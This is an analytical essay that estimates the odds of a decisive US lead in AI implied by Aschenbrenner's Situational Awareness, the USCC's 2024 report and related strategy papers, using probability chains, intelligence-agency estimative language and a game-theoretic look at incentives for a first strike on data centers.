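# The odds of a decisive US lead in AI implied by four strategy documents

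## The four documents and how to read odds out of them

Between June 2024 and March 2025, four documents shaped an American argument over whether the United States should try to win a race to superhuman AI. Two are essays by people from AI companies, one is a government commission's report to Congress, and one is a strategy paper by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives. All four treat advanced AI as a source of national power and recommend a policy, but none gives a numerical probability that the US or its allies would end up dominant. The recommendations still depend on that probability, because a policy that makes sense at even odds may be reckless at one in twenty.

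The earliest of the four is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page document that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner self-published in June 2024. Fortune (2025) described it as a call for governments and investors to see how soon AGI might arrive and what was at stake if the US fell behind. Aschenbrenner wants the US to secure its AI labs against theft, build its computing clusters at home, and hold a lead over China long enough to make superintelligence safe and offer its rivals a settlement.

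Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay for general readers. Most of it describes what AI might do for health, poverty and work. A few paragraphs recommend an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in AI, keep chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that back it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) came out on November 19 with the approval of all 12 commissioners. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

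*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the last of the four and dates from March 2025. It advises governments to deter any state's bid for sole dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a regime the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It also advises them to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to build up their own strength.

### What the authors stand to gain

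Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund with the same name as his essay. According to his website, its anchor investors are Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He has put almost all his own net worth into the fund, a spokesperson said in Goldman (2026), *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. It survived with about $10 billion and kept its stake in Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported, so part of Aschenbrenner's fortune now depends on Amodei's company. In a letter to investors on November 24, he reported a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year through September, and forecast full superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*.

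A fund like this profits when the world spends heavily on AI, whether or not the US dominates. If money has biased Aschenbrenner's judgment, the bias is more likely to show in the dates he predicts and his enthusiasm for new data centers than in his view of who wins.

Amodei has a more direct interest, because fast scaling and chip restrictions on adversaries would both help Anthropic against Chinese competitors. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark asked whether the case for "scaling quickly" is a self-serving way to avoid regulation, but left the question to others. Amodei had anticipated this suspicion, writing that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits. His pages on geopolitics are also among the least rosy in the essay, which salesmanship alone would not explain.

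The Commission has nothing to sell, though one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts. Its view probably comes from its mandate. Congress charged it in 2000 with reporting on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and people who spend each year on that question will find the danger of falling behind China easier to see than the danger of building AGI at all. Its plan would still send money to industry. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the US must be the first mover and would have to do this through contracts with AI companies.

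Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the MAIM paper with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang. Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and has worked for the US military, and he has since become head of AI at Meta. Their proposal would restrain the boldest projects of companies like these, but it would also have governments buy AI-enabled weapons and subsidize the industry's chip supply, so their interests give them reasons both to oppose it and to favor it.

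### Ahead and dominant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Tegmark credits this definition to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI taking over AI research, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next.

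The four documents don't all use these words in the same way, so a country could be first to one document's threshold and second to another's. The Commission's definition of AGI starts at the human level but adds that such systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

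A lead is the number of months or years by which one side's best AI is ahead of the other's. A decisive lead is one large enough to let its holder dominate rivals militarily and economically whatever they do. Outsiders can at least try to measure a lead by testing models, but whether it is decisive also depends on whether a rival can still use its armies, factories and nuclear missiles to resist. For example, a six-month lead in AI is not decisive if the rival's missiles still work.

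How long a lead would be enough depends on how fast AI can be turned into weapons. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a comparison. By his figures, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years suffered 292 deaths and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give the same advantage, because the AI would quickly do decades' worth of military research. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough.

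Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its adversaries in most respects, but their nuclear deterrent still holds. With a "strategic monopoly", the deterrent fails too, and rivals survive only if the winner lets them. Only the monopoly meets the definition of a decisive lead, because under subnuclear dominance a nuclear-armed rival can still threaten to retaliate. Amodei's coalition seeks less than either, at least at first. Its goal is a "clear advantage", which he says may be temporary.

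### The chain from a lead to dominance

A forecast of dominance therefore bundles several claims together, and it helps to price them separately:

P(dominance) = a × k × d

In this formula, a is the chance that the US or its allies are ahead when someone is close to superintelligence, k is the chance that their lead then survives theft and sabotage, and d is the chance that a surviving lead proves decisive. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the multiplication holds even if the three are not independent.

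Take an analyst who is fairly sure the US will be ahead and says 0.8. She gives the lead an even chance of surviving spies and saboteurs, 0.5, and puts 0.6 on a surviving lead being decisive. Then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The numbers are illustrative, not anyone's forecast. They show how a person can confidently say "we are ahead" and still put the chance of dominance at only one in four.

The other 76% covers three very different outcomes. In 20 cases out of 100, the US was not ahead at the critical time, and some of those cases may end with China dominant. In 40, the US was ahead but lost its lead to theft or sabotage. In the remaining 16, the US kept its lead but the lead was not decisive, which might be a livable outcome.

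Confidence in one factor raises the total little when the others are low. If the analyst became certain that the US would be ahead, her total would rise only from 0.24 to 0.30. If she instead raised k from 0.5 to 0.9, because the labs had become very hard to rob or attack, it would rise to 0.43. For dominance to be as likely as not, three equal factors would each have to be about 0.8.

The factors also can't be set independently, because they affect each other. A fast intelligence explosion raises d, because a short lead then counts for more. It also lowers k, because it gives the trailing side a stronger reason to wreck the leader's data centers while it still can. Aschenbrenner concedes this incentive in a footnote, and Hendrycks and colleagues build their proposal on it. Anyone who argues for a very high d should explain how that affects k.

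The chain omits the possibility that a trailing country might become dominant by stealing or sabotaging the leader's work, so the product somewhat understates the total chance of dominance. A more serious omission is the possibility that whoever builds superintelligence can't control it. Tegmark thinks this is very likely because AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and he therefore calls the contest a suicide race. That danger should be counted among the harms of racing, and no value of a, k or d includes it.

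### Two senses of implied odds

Without a stated number, a reader can infer odds from an author's wording or recommendation, and the two methods can give different answers.

The recommendation shows what its author must believe for the advice to be sound, but it is only a loose guide to the odds. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and a government might fund a crash program with a one-in-ten chance of success if it thought the alternative was Chinese dominance. For the recommendation to be sound, the policy must improve the prospects enough to outweigh its risks, and how much is enough depends on how good or bad the author thinks each outcome would be. Two people who agree on the odds could want opposite policies because one is more afraid of Beijing and the other is more afraid of losing control of AI. If the odds implied by an author's wording are too low to justify the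 recommendation, the policy depends on a hope the author has not defended.

For wording, the US intelligence agencies have an official scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. It tells analysts to choose from two matching sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
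|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The practice goes back to Sherman Kent of the CIA, whose *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) gives the example of an airfield seen in a reconnaissance photograph. Every aircraft on the field is military, and the support buildings look military too. Kent put the probability that it is a military airfield at perhaps 90 percent, and wrote that the briefer needs a word to show that this isn't certain.

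In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects Western labs "by default" to be well ahead in algorithms. On the scale, "I expect" most naturally corresponds to "likely" or "very likely", which is 55 to 95%. That range is inferred from two words and covers only algorithms, and Aschenbrenner gives no figure.

Much of the vocabulary in these documents has no place on the scale. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of months "could be decisive", which is compatible with a probability of 5% or 70%. The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, meaning how good the analyst thinks the evidence is, and forbids stating both in the same sentence. Essayists often blur the two. Amodei introduces the entente as his "current guess at the best way" to give democracies the upper hand. From this a reader can learn how firmly he holds the plan, but almost nothing about whether it would work.

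Each of these documents also exists to promote a policy, whereas the directive bars analysts from letting a preferred policy shape their judgments. An advocate has reasons to err in both directions, overstating the danger to justify acting and overstating how near success is to make acting seem worthwhile. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls that even there, only a tiny percentage used the scale. For essays, an honest reading can at best narrow the odds to a range about two bands wide.

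### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Most of the confident sentences in the four documents are conditional forecasts, which hold only if some policy is adopted or some event occurs. Reading them as outright forecasts inflates the odds. Suppose an author gives the US a 60% chance of dominance if it secures its labs and 10% if it doesn't, and the chance that it secures them is 30%. The outright forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. A reader who took 60% as the outright forecast would overstate the odds by more than a factor of two.

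This also explains how Aschenbrenner can expect the West to be well ahead by default and write, a paragraph later, that "on the current course" it will surrender the advantage completely. The first forecast is for a race in which nobody steals anything, and the second is for a race with security as it stood in 2024.

How much a forecast's condition assumes also matters. Amodei writes that "if we can do all this", democracies will lead on the world stage. "All this" includes gaining a clear advantage in AI and turning it into "robust military superiority", so the conclusion follows almost by definition. The forecast can be close to certain and still be very little help in estimating the odds, because nearly all the doubt is about whether the condition will be met.

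A forecast conditional on a policy also has to account for how the policy can change the rival's behavior. Tegmark holds that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race as well. If he is right, adding the policy's direct benefit to today's odds would overstate the chance of success, because China would be trying harder than it is now.

Aschenbrenner goes further than most advocates by forecasting part of the condition his argument depends on. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) page summarizes his essay as predicting some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. But he also warns that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months of June 2024, or by the middle of 2026. On those dates, the government project could start after the breakthroughs have leaked.

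## Situational Awareness and a lead that only a government project can keep

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States has a large lead over China in AI and is about to lose it to spies. He believes only a government project could keep that lead, and he expects one to begin by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone recommends it. On this view, the odds of American dominance depend mostly on how early the project starts.

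### The default lead and the ways to lose it

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that at least half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from bigger computing clusters. In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of Situational Awareness on China, he expects Western labs to stay well ahead in algorithms by default, because they have much of the talent and made all the recent breakthroughs. He adds that they have stopped publishing their methods, which used to help Chinese companies build decent models. Within a few years, he writes, the algorithmic advantage "may well be equivalent to a 10x (or even 100x) bigger cluster".

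Situational Awareness estimates that the compute behind the largest models grows about threefold a year and that algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. The second figure has good support. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Together, the two trends give a roughly tenfold gain each year. A rival whose clusters match America's but whose algorithms are one-tenth as efficient is therefore about one year behind, and a rival whose algorithms are one-hundredth as efficient is about two years behind. This conversion to years is an inference from the paper's growth rates. Situational Awareness calls for a two-year lead for safety, which the US would reach only at the top of the paper's range for the algorithmic gap, unless it also had more compute.

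Situational Awareness doesn't count on the US having more compute than China. China can already make 7-nanometer chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and the paper estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B is only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent in performance per dollar. Chips that cost more to make would still be affordable, because making the processor itself accounts for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and such chips are only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. The paper leaves open how many 7-nanometer chips China could produce. It treats power as the bigger concern. The trillion-dollar cluster it foresees for about 2030 would need 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production, and China has added roughly as much capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has. The paper calls it "quite plausible" that China will outbuild the US, and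 a Chinese cluster ten times bigger would cancel a tenfold US edge in algorithms.

Theft would end the US lead much sooner. A spy could steal the algorithmic secrets or the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. According to Situational Awareness, a person could explain the top layer of the secrets in an hour-long phone call. Stolen algorithms would let China match the US during the approach to AGI. Stolen weights for an AI that can do AI research would let China start its own intelligence explosion from the same point, even if it had been far behind the day before. The paper's security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, describes how weak the labs' protections were in 2024. Google DeepMind, which it considers perhaps the best-protected lab, rated its own security at zero on a scale of zero to four.

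In the June 2024 interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that secrecy would give the US a two-year lead. When he asked why China couldn't find the next method for itself, Aschenbrenner pointed to the German atomic bomb project. Enrico Fermi kept quiet about measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and the Germans went on with heavy water, which was the wrong path. Patel answered that inventions tend to come to several people at about the same time, as the light bulb did. Aschenbrenner insisted that the lead would be two years if the labs locked down, because the US has much better scientists. The graphite episode and the light bulb are each only one case. If Patel is right, the default lead is shorter than Aschenbrenner thinks, even if nobody steals anything.

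### How long a lead has to be

Situational Awareness relies mainly on the Gulf War to argue that a lead in AI would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By the paper's figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq over 3,000, and the death tolls were about as lopsided. The paper attributes the victory to the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

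*Situational Awareness* supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speedup of at least tenfold. At exactly tenfold, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20- to 30-year technological lead that the US-led coalition had in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would equal only ten years, so the low end of the paper's "year or two or three" falls short of the Gulf War lead unless progress is faster still. At fivefold, the US would need a lead of four to six years to match it.

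The comparison has two other weaknesses. The coalition had spent those decades building its weapons and training people to use them, while a superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this problem. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a claim that needs separate examination. He was more careful with Patel than in the essay. He told Patel he had "some uncertainty" about how easily the advantage would come, and was "pretty confident" of a 30-year lead if the US had superintelligence, two years and the robots.

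A lead of months needs a different explanation, because even at ten times the normal pace, three months brings only two and a half years of military progress. Aschenbrenner relies on the intelligence explosion itself. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within a year, a few months could separate two very different kinds of system, and the better one might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. He calls this "plausible". In the interview, he compares it to the few hundred Spaniards who toppled the Aztec Empire with a modest technological edge, cunning and disease. This is much weaker support than he has for the longer lead.

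Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety, and says that having two years rather than two months "could easily make all the difference". He thinks the US may have to stop for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it can control what it is building. With a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead after stopping, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop.

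I find this the most persuasive part of the essay, but it works against the Gulf War argument because a pause would use up part of the military lead. After a six-month pause, the remaining 18 months would equal 15 years of military technology at the tenfold rate, less than the coalition had over Iraq. A government that refused to accept any reduction in its military advantage would lose the safety margin that Aschenbrenner offers as a main reason to seek the lead.

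### What he recommends and what he only predicts

Situational Awareness bases its program on the ways the lead could disappear. It says labs must tighten security now, starting with the precautions that secretive trading firms already take and moving on to data centers with no outside network connection, vetted staff and secure government workrooms. To the objection that this would slow research, it replies that a lab working at 90% speed and keeping its discoveries is better off than one working at full speed and losing them all. Over three years, a lab slowed by 10% would lose less than four months of progress.

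In Situational Awareness' chapter *The Project*, the leading labs next merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, in something like a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies join an inner circle modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Countries in a wider circle, including dictatorships, receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

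The US would make China an offer last, "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and, as Aschenbrenner told Patel, a fixed ratio of compute.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim about the project is descriptive. He thinks officials will take over once they understand superintelligence, just as Congress went from ignoring COVID to spending over 10% of GDP on it within weeks. He calls the project "inevitable", which would be 95% or above on the intelligence agencies' probability scale. In the interview he said there was no world in which the government would stay out, but he called the project itself only "reasonably likely", which is closer to 55 to 80%. The estimates differ partly because he would count anything from a defense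 contractor's relationship with the Pentagon to outright nationalization as a project. The looser forms are more likely to happen but less likely to keep the work secret.

Situational Awareness argues that the government ought to run an AGI project and start it early. If the paper is right that such a project will happen anyway, this recommendation can change only the timing, the membership of the coalition and the competence of the people in charge. The paper expresses doubts about their competence, and the Manhattan Project's history supports those doubts. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in 1939, Fermi received $6,000 at first, and the full effort began only in December 1941. A similar delay would use up the two-year lead.

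Patel also objected that merging rival research teams might slow them down. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google, which had merged two AI labs with some mess but no lasting harm. Patel replied that those labs already belonged to one company. They also merged long before any deadline of this kind.

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have so far been more accurate than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, Dubach found no voluntary merger of the labs, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, and noted that export controls had loosened. Dubach treats the political verdict as provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

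### The odds with and without the project

Situational Awareness gives no figure for the chance of American dominance, and Aschenbrenner gave Patel none either. The closest thing to one comes from an unnamed security expert, who told Aschenbrenner that even after a full private crash program, China would still "likely" be able to steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The expert said that getting that chance down to single digits would take, more or less, a government project.

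On the agencies' scale, "likely" theft means the weights stay safe 20 to 45% of the time, even with a crash program, which nobody had begun. With a government project, they might stay safe more than 90% of the time, but the expert said a project was necessary for that result without saying it would be enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project using existing suppliers could install Chinese-compromised parts in its own data centers, and that moving those supply chains to the US would take years.

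The two kinds of theft affect different factors in the chain. Leaked algorithms shrink the lead before anyone is close to superintelligence, so they lower a, the chance of being ahead at that point. Stolen weights and sabotage lower k, the chance that the lead then survives. The length of the remaining lead determines d, the chance that it is decisive.

That makes three cases: no project, a late project that protects the weights after the algorithms have leaked, and an early project that protects both. The values below are inferences from his wording, each given as a central guess followed by a plausible range.

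| Factor | No project | Late project | Early project |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: ahead near superintelligence | 0.6 (0.4–0.7) | 0.6 (0.4–0.7) | 0.85 (0.8–0.9) |
| k: lead survives theft and sabotage | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) | 0.7 (0.55–0.85) | 0.7 (0.55–0.85) |
| d: surviving lead is decisive | 0.35 (0.05–0.7) | 0.35 (0.05–0.7) | 0.85 (0.8–0.95) |
| Chance of dominance | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The 0.85 for a comes from "I expect Western labs to be well ahead". Without an early project, Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the algorithms and draw level. If the chance of that is 75%, and the odds in the race are then even, a is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.6. The 0.85 for d reflects "pretty confident" and a lead of two years. The 0.35 reflects "plausible" and a lead of months, and its range is wide because "plausible" is very vague. For k, the 0.7 combines a 95% chance of stopping theft with a 75%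 chance of stopping sabotage. The 75% isn't based on any wording in Situational Awareness, which calls the incentives for a first strike "tremendous" but never estimates how often one would succeed.

An outright forecast also needs the chance of each case. "The secrets probably won't be locked down", he told Patel, and although he then denied being confident about it, "probably" leaves 20 to 45% for an early project. If early, late and no project have chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, then

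0.3 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.04 ≈ 0.24.

Situational Awareness implies roughly a one-in-four chance that the US or its allies dominate, and about an even chance if the government acts early. Shifting every guess behind the first figure in the same direction lowers it to 8% or raises it to 53%. Even 53% is far below the confidence suggested by the tone of the essay, which many readers will remember as a prediction of American victory.

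*Situational Awareness* sums up its case by calling a healthy democratic lead "the main—perhaps the only—hope we have". This ranks its plan above the alternatives, but someone could agree while giving the plan only a one-in-ten chance of working.

There may be a way to raise k without a full takeover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is working on the highest grade of lab security, meant to withstand the most capable states. It agrees with Aschenbrenner that on the default path labs will probably not reach this level before AI automates AI research. It aims to enable labs to switch to this level within three to six months of deciding to, with help from governments and cloud companies. If that works, it could achieve much of the government project's purpose without a merger, though someone would still have to make the decision in time.

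### Why rivals would strike first

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that everyone will have "a big incentive" to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before one side gains a permanent lead. This is a bigger problem for his plan than its placement in a footnote implies, because the incentive grows with the size of the lead he wants.

Suppose a trailing country expects the leader to dominate it with probability d if it does nothing, and that this would cost it L. An attack on the leader's data centers succeeds with probability s, and brings retaliation that costs W whether it succeeds or not. Attacking then pays when

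s × d × L > W.

Suppose an attack works 60% of the time, and retaliation is 40% as bad as being dominated, which is a loss of L. If the American lead is a matter of months and its chance of being decisive, d, is 0.35, an attack prevents an expected loss of 0.21 L. That is less than the 0.4 L lost to retaliation, so the rival waits. If the lead is two years and d is 0.85, an attack prevents an expected loss of 0.51 L, so the rival attacks. The numbers are illustrative, but for any values, a lead that looks more decisive gives the rival a stronger reason to attack.

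Aschenbrenner has an answer for each of the other three terms. Fortified data centers would lower s, but that looks hard to achieve for a site that draws 100 gigawatts. As Patel said, such a site can't move or hide, and a cruise missile could hit it.

To raise W, he would threaten nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did over West Berlin. He calls this "a terrible option" and also the only one. The threat works only if the US knows who attacked, and he concedes that China could sabotage a data center anonymously. His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program. He also said that the US should be working on a Stuxnet for the Chinese project, so he evidently expects both sides to attempt sabotage.

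The offer to China is meant to lower L, since losing is less terrible when the winner promises to leave you alone. I think it comes too late. Aschenbrenner would have the US make the offer when it is clear that the US will win, which is also when d is close to 1 and China has the most reason to act. China would have to wait through the dangerous period expecting a generous offer later, from a country that by then could break its word without consequence. When Patel began to question whether such a promise would be credible, Aschenbrenner answered that AIs would help to enforce it, but didn't say whose AIs.

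*Against Aschenbrenner* accuses him of being too optimistic that AGI won't lead to nuclear war. He acknowledges the danger, writing of "a real chance" that the race ends against the backdrop of a world war, but he doesn't lower his own plan's prospects to account for it. If the threat of attack reduces k from 0.7 to 0.4, the chance of dominance with an early project falls from 0.51 to 0.29.

### Treaties, and the race itself

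Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty in which the two countries agree to slow down "fanciful" and says the odds of a good-enough one "seem slim", which would be under 20% on the agencies' scale. He argues that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s held because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by doubling its stock would have gained almost nothing. A treaty that took everyone to zero would be unstable, because the first country to build a few bombs would have everyone else at its mercy. He thinks an AI treaty would be unstable for the same reason. If three months of secret racing could win everything, each side would cheat for fear that the other already was.

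The argument holds only if a short lead is decisive, and Aschenbrenner has less evidence for that than for any of his other claims. Cheating would also have to go unnoticed for months, but Patel observed that satellites can see the data centers and the power they draw. That visibility makes a cluster easier to inspect as well as easy to bomb. Aschenbrenner proposes a verified limit on compute as part of the deal after an American victory, so he must think that inspection can work under some conditions. He would say that a clear winner removes the temptation to break out, but the loser might still be tempted, and nobody could stop the winner.

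*Against Aschenbrenner* also faults him for neglecting a pause and for being too pessimistic about cooperation. I agree about the pause, because he considers a six-month delay by a country that is already ahead but hardly considers a delay by both countries.

Other critics worry that the essay helps create the race it describes. Richard Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, thinks some of the proposals for securing labs are easy wins but doubts the broader argument about racing China. Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether the essay would awaken China, since people there would obviously read it. Aschenbrenner called it "a tough trade-off". He said that the idea of AGI was already widely known, and that a government project would need broad bipartisan support, which nobody could build in private.

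That is a reasonable defense of publishing. It doesn't settle whether China would have raced anyway, and he doesn't claim to know. He told Patel he was "really uncertain" how seriously China took AGI, and in the essay he asks only that the US "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. That assumption makes sense as a precaution, but it needs evidence if it is meant as a forecast, and a crash program based on it could make it true. He did not bring the idea of a race with China to Washington, though. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, and cites Axios reporters who heard about beating China in every background conversation with President Biden's senior aides.

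In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks advocates of such races what they would do after winning. John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow at once, which might have preserved America's nuclear monopoly, but the US was never going to do it. Aschenbrenner's plan is to enforce nonproliferation on everyone else, as he says the US did with nuclear weapons. That doesn't quite fit the history, because the US let its monopoly lapse in 1949, and five countries, including the Soviet Union and China, had the bomb by the time the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty was a bargain among armed rivals, so it is weak evidence that a dominant power can impose terms, or would choose to.

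### When good timelines make the odds worse

Patel doubted the dates mostly because he doubted the intelligence explosion. He argued that the world has perhaps 100 times as many researchers as a century ago without 100 times the progress, and that factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, so he questioned why millions of AI researchers should get results within a year. Aschenbrenner accepted that ideas get harder to find, but he expected research effort to grow by a factor of 100,000 or more, when perhaps a factor of ten would keep progress steady. He also argued that AI research doesn't require physical work like farming or mining. He conceded "a real scenario where we stagnate" if labs ran out of training data and found no way around it, and said the answer would be fairly clear by 2025 or 2026.

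Dubach found in May 2026 that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts in "Situational Awareness" had come true, had gained support or were on track. The essay forecasts that the intelligence explosion will be under way by 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030.

This vindicates his view of the technology but lowers the odds of dominance. His plan needs a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure and merge the labs. If the explosion comes on the essay's schedule and the government is no further along than Dubach found it, an early project is much less likely than it was when he wrote the essay. If its chance drops from 30% to 10% and the late project's chance rises by the same amount, the implied odds of dominance fall from about 24% to about 16%.

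## The US–China Commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project in June 2024. Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for one. Aschenbrenner had explained at length how such a project might win, but the Commission wrote almost nothing about its chances, so readers have to infer its view of the odds mostly from the recommendation itself.

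### What the Commission asked for

The first recommendation in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is that Congress create and pay for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, whose purpose would be to race to AGI and obtain it. This chapter of the Commission's annual report covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. Its definition of AGI begins with systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and ends close to superintelligence. A program could meet the first part of this definition years before the second, so it isn't clear when the program would have achieved its goal.

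The Commission proposes giving the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, to hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies. A company is more willing to build a data center for a customer that has committed to several years of payments than for one that depends on each year's budget. The Commission also proposes that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items that AI development needs. DX is the higher of the Pentagon's two priority ratings for orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. The project's data centers would therefore get chips and transformers before commercial data centers.

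The Commission set no budget, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios that the commissioners "sort of left that to the executive branch".

Both mechanisms, money and priority, would speed up development but wouldn't protect secrets. In the chain from a lead to dominance, they can raise a, the chance that the US is ahead when someone is close to superintelligence, but they do little for k, the chance that the lead then survives theft and sabotage. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project largely because he thought only a government could keep spies out. The Commission's version could send billions of dollars to labs that spies have already entered, which would make it more like his "no project" case, but with more computers.

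### Who the Commission thinks is ahead

The Commission describes the US and China as "neck-and-neck" overall in the four technologies the chapter covers, but adds that the leader varies by technology. China has a clear advantage in batteries and seems to be an early leader in quantum communications. In AI, the Commission finds the US ahead on most of the factors that matter.

| Part of AI | Who was ahead in 2024 | Evidence USCC gives |
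|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | US and its partners | Chinese makers are about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips |
| Computing power and cloud | US | Three American companies have 67% of the world cloud market, and three Chinese companies about 8% |
| Models | US | Chinese companies are at least one or two years behind |
| Data | Mixed | US data is better and more diverse, but China has more from surveillance and daily life |
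| Elite researchers | US, by a shrinking margin | 57% of the top 2% worked in the US in 2022 and 12% in China, against 65% and under 3% in 2019 |

The figures for models come from people's impressions. In February 2024, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said they were at least two years behind. By June, some analysts thought that Baidu's and Zhipu's best models matched GPT-4 on some measures. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the gap on those measures was about 15 months. These estimates roughly agree and put the lead at or a little below the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

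Several of the chapter's forecasts fit the intelligence agencies' probability scale. The most useful one here is USCC's forecast that China on its own is "not likely" to close the gap in producing the best AI chips in large numbers, unless the technology changes. On that scale, "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, which leaves a 55 to 80% chance that the US keeps its advantage in chips.

The Commission's own evidence weakens that forecast, because China doesn't have to rely only on its own chips. The voice recognition company iFlytek, which Washington blacklisted in 2019, has rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips, and Reuters found Chinese state-linked organizations using restricted chips through Amazon's cloud. The Commission also notes that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that commercial uses need. China could therefore have enough for its military even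 if it is far behind in total computing power.

### The evidence that AGI would shift the balance of power

The Commission states in the chapter's abstract that a country with a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". At the start of the AI section, it writes that leadership in AI "has the potential to reshape the global balance of power". In the closing discussion, it writes that the balance "could shift" toward the Chinese military if China overtakes the US in developing and deploying these technologies at scale. "Will" sounds close to certain, while "potential" and "could" are compatible with almost any probability.

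All three statements are about AI or technology in general. The Commission's AI section is more than 25 pages long but doesn't discuss AGI, and neither does the AI part of its conclusions. The chapter therefore contains no argument that AGI would give its owner a decisive lead, and it doesn't cover an intelligence explosion or how many months of lead would matter.
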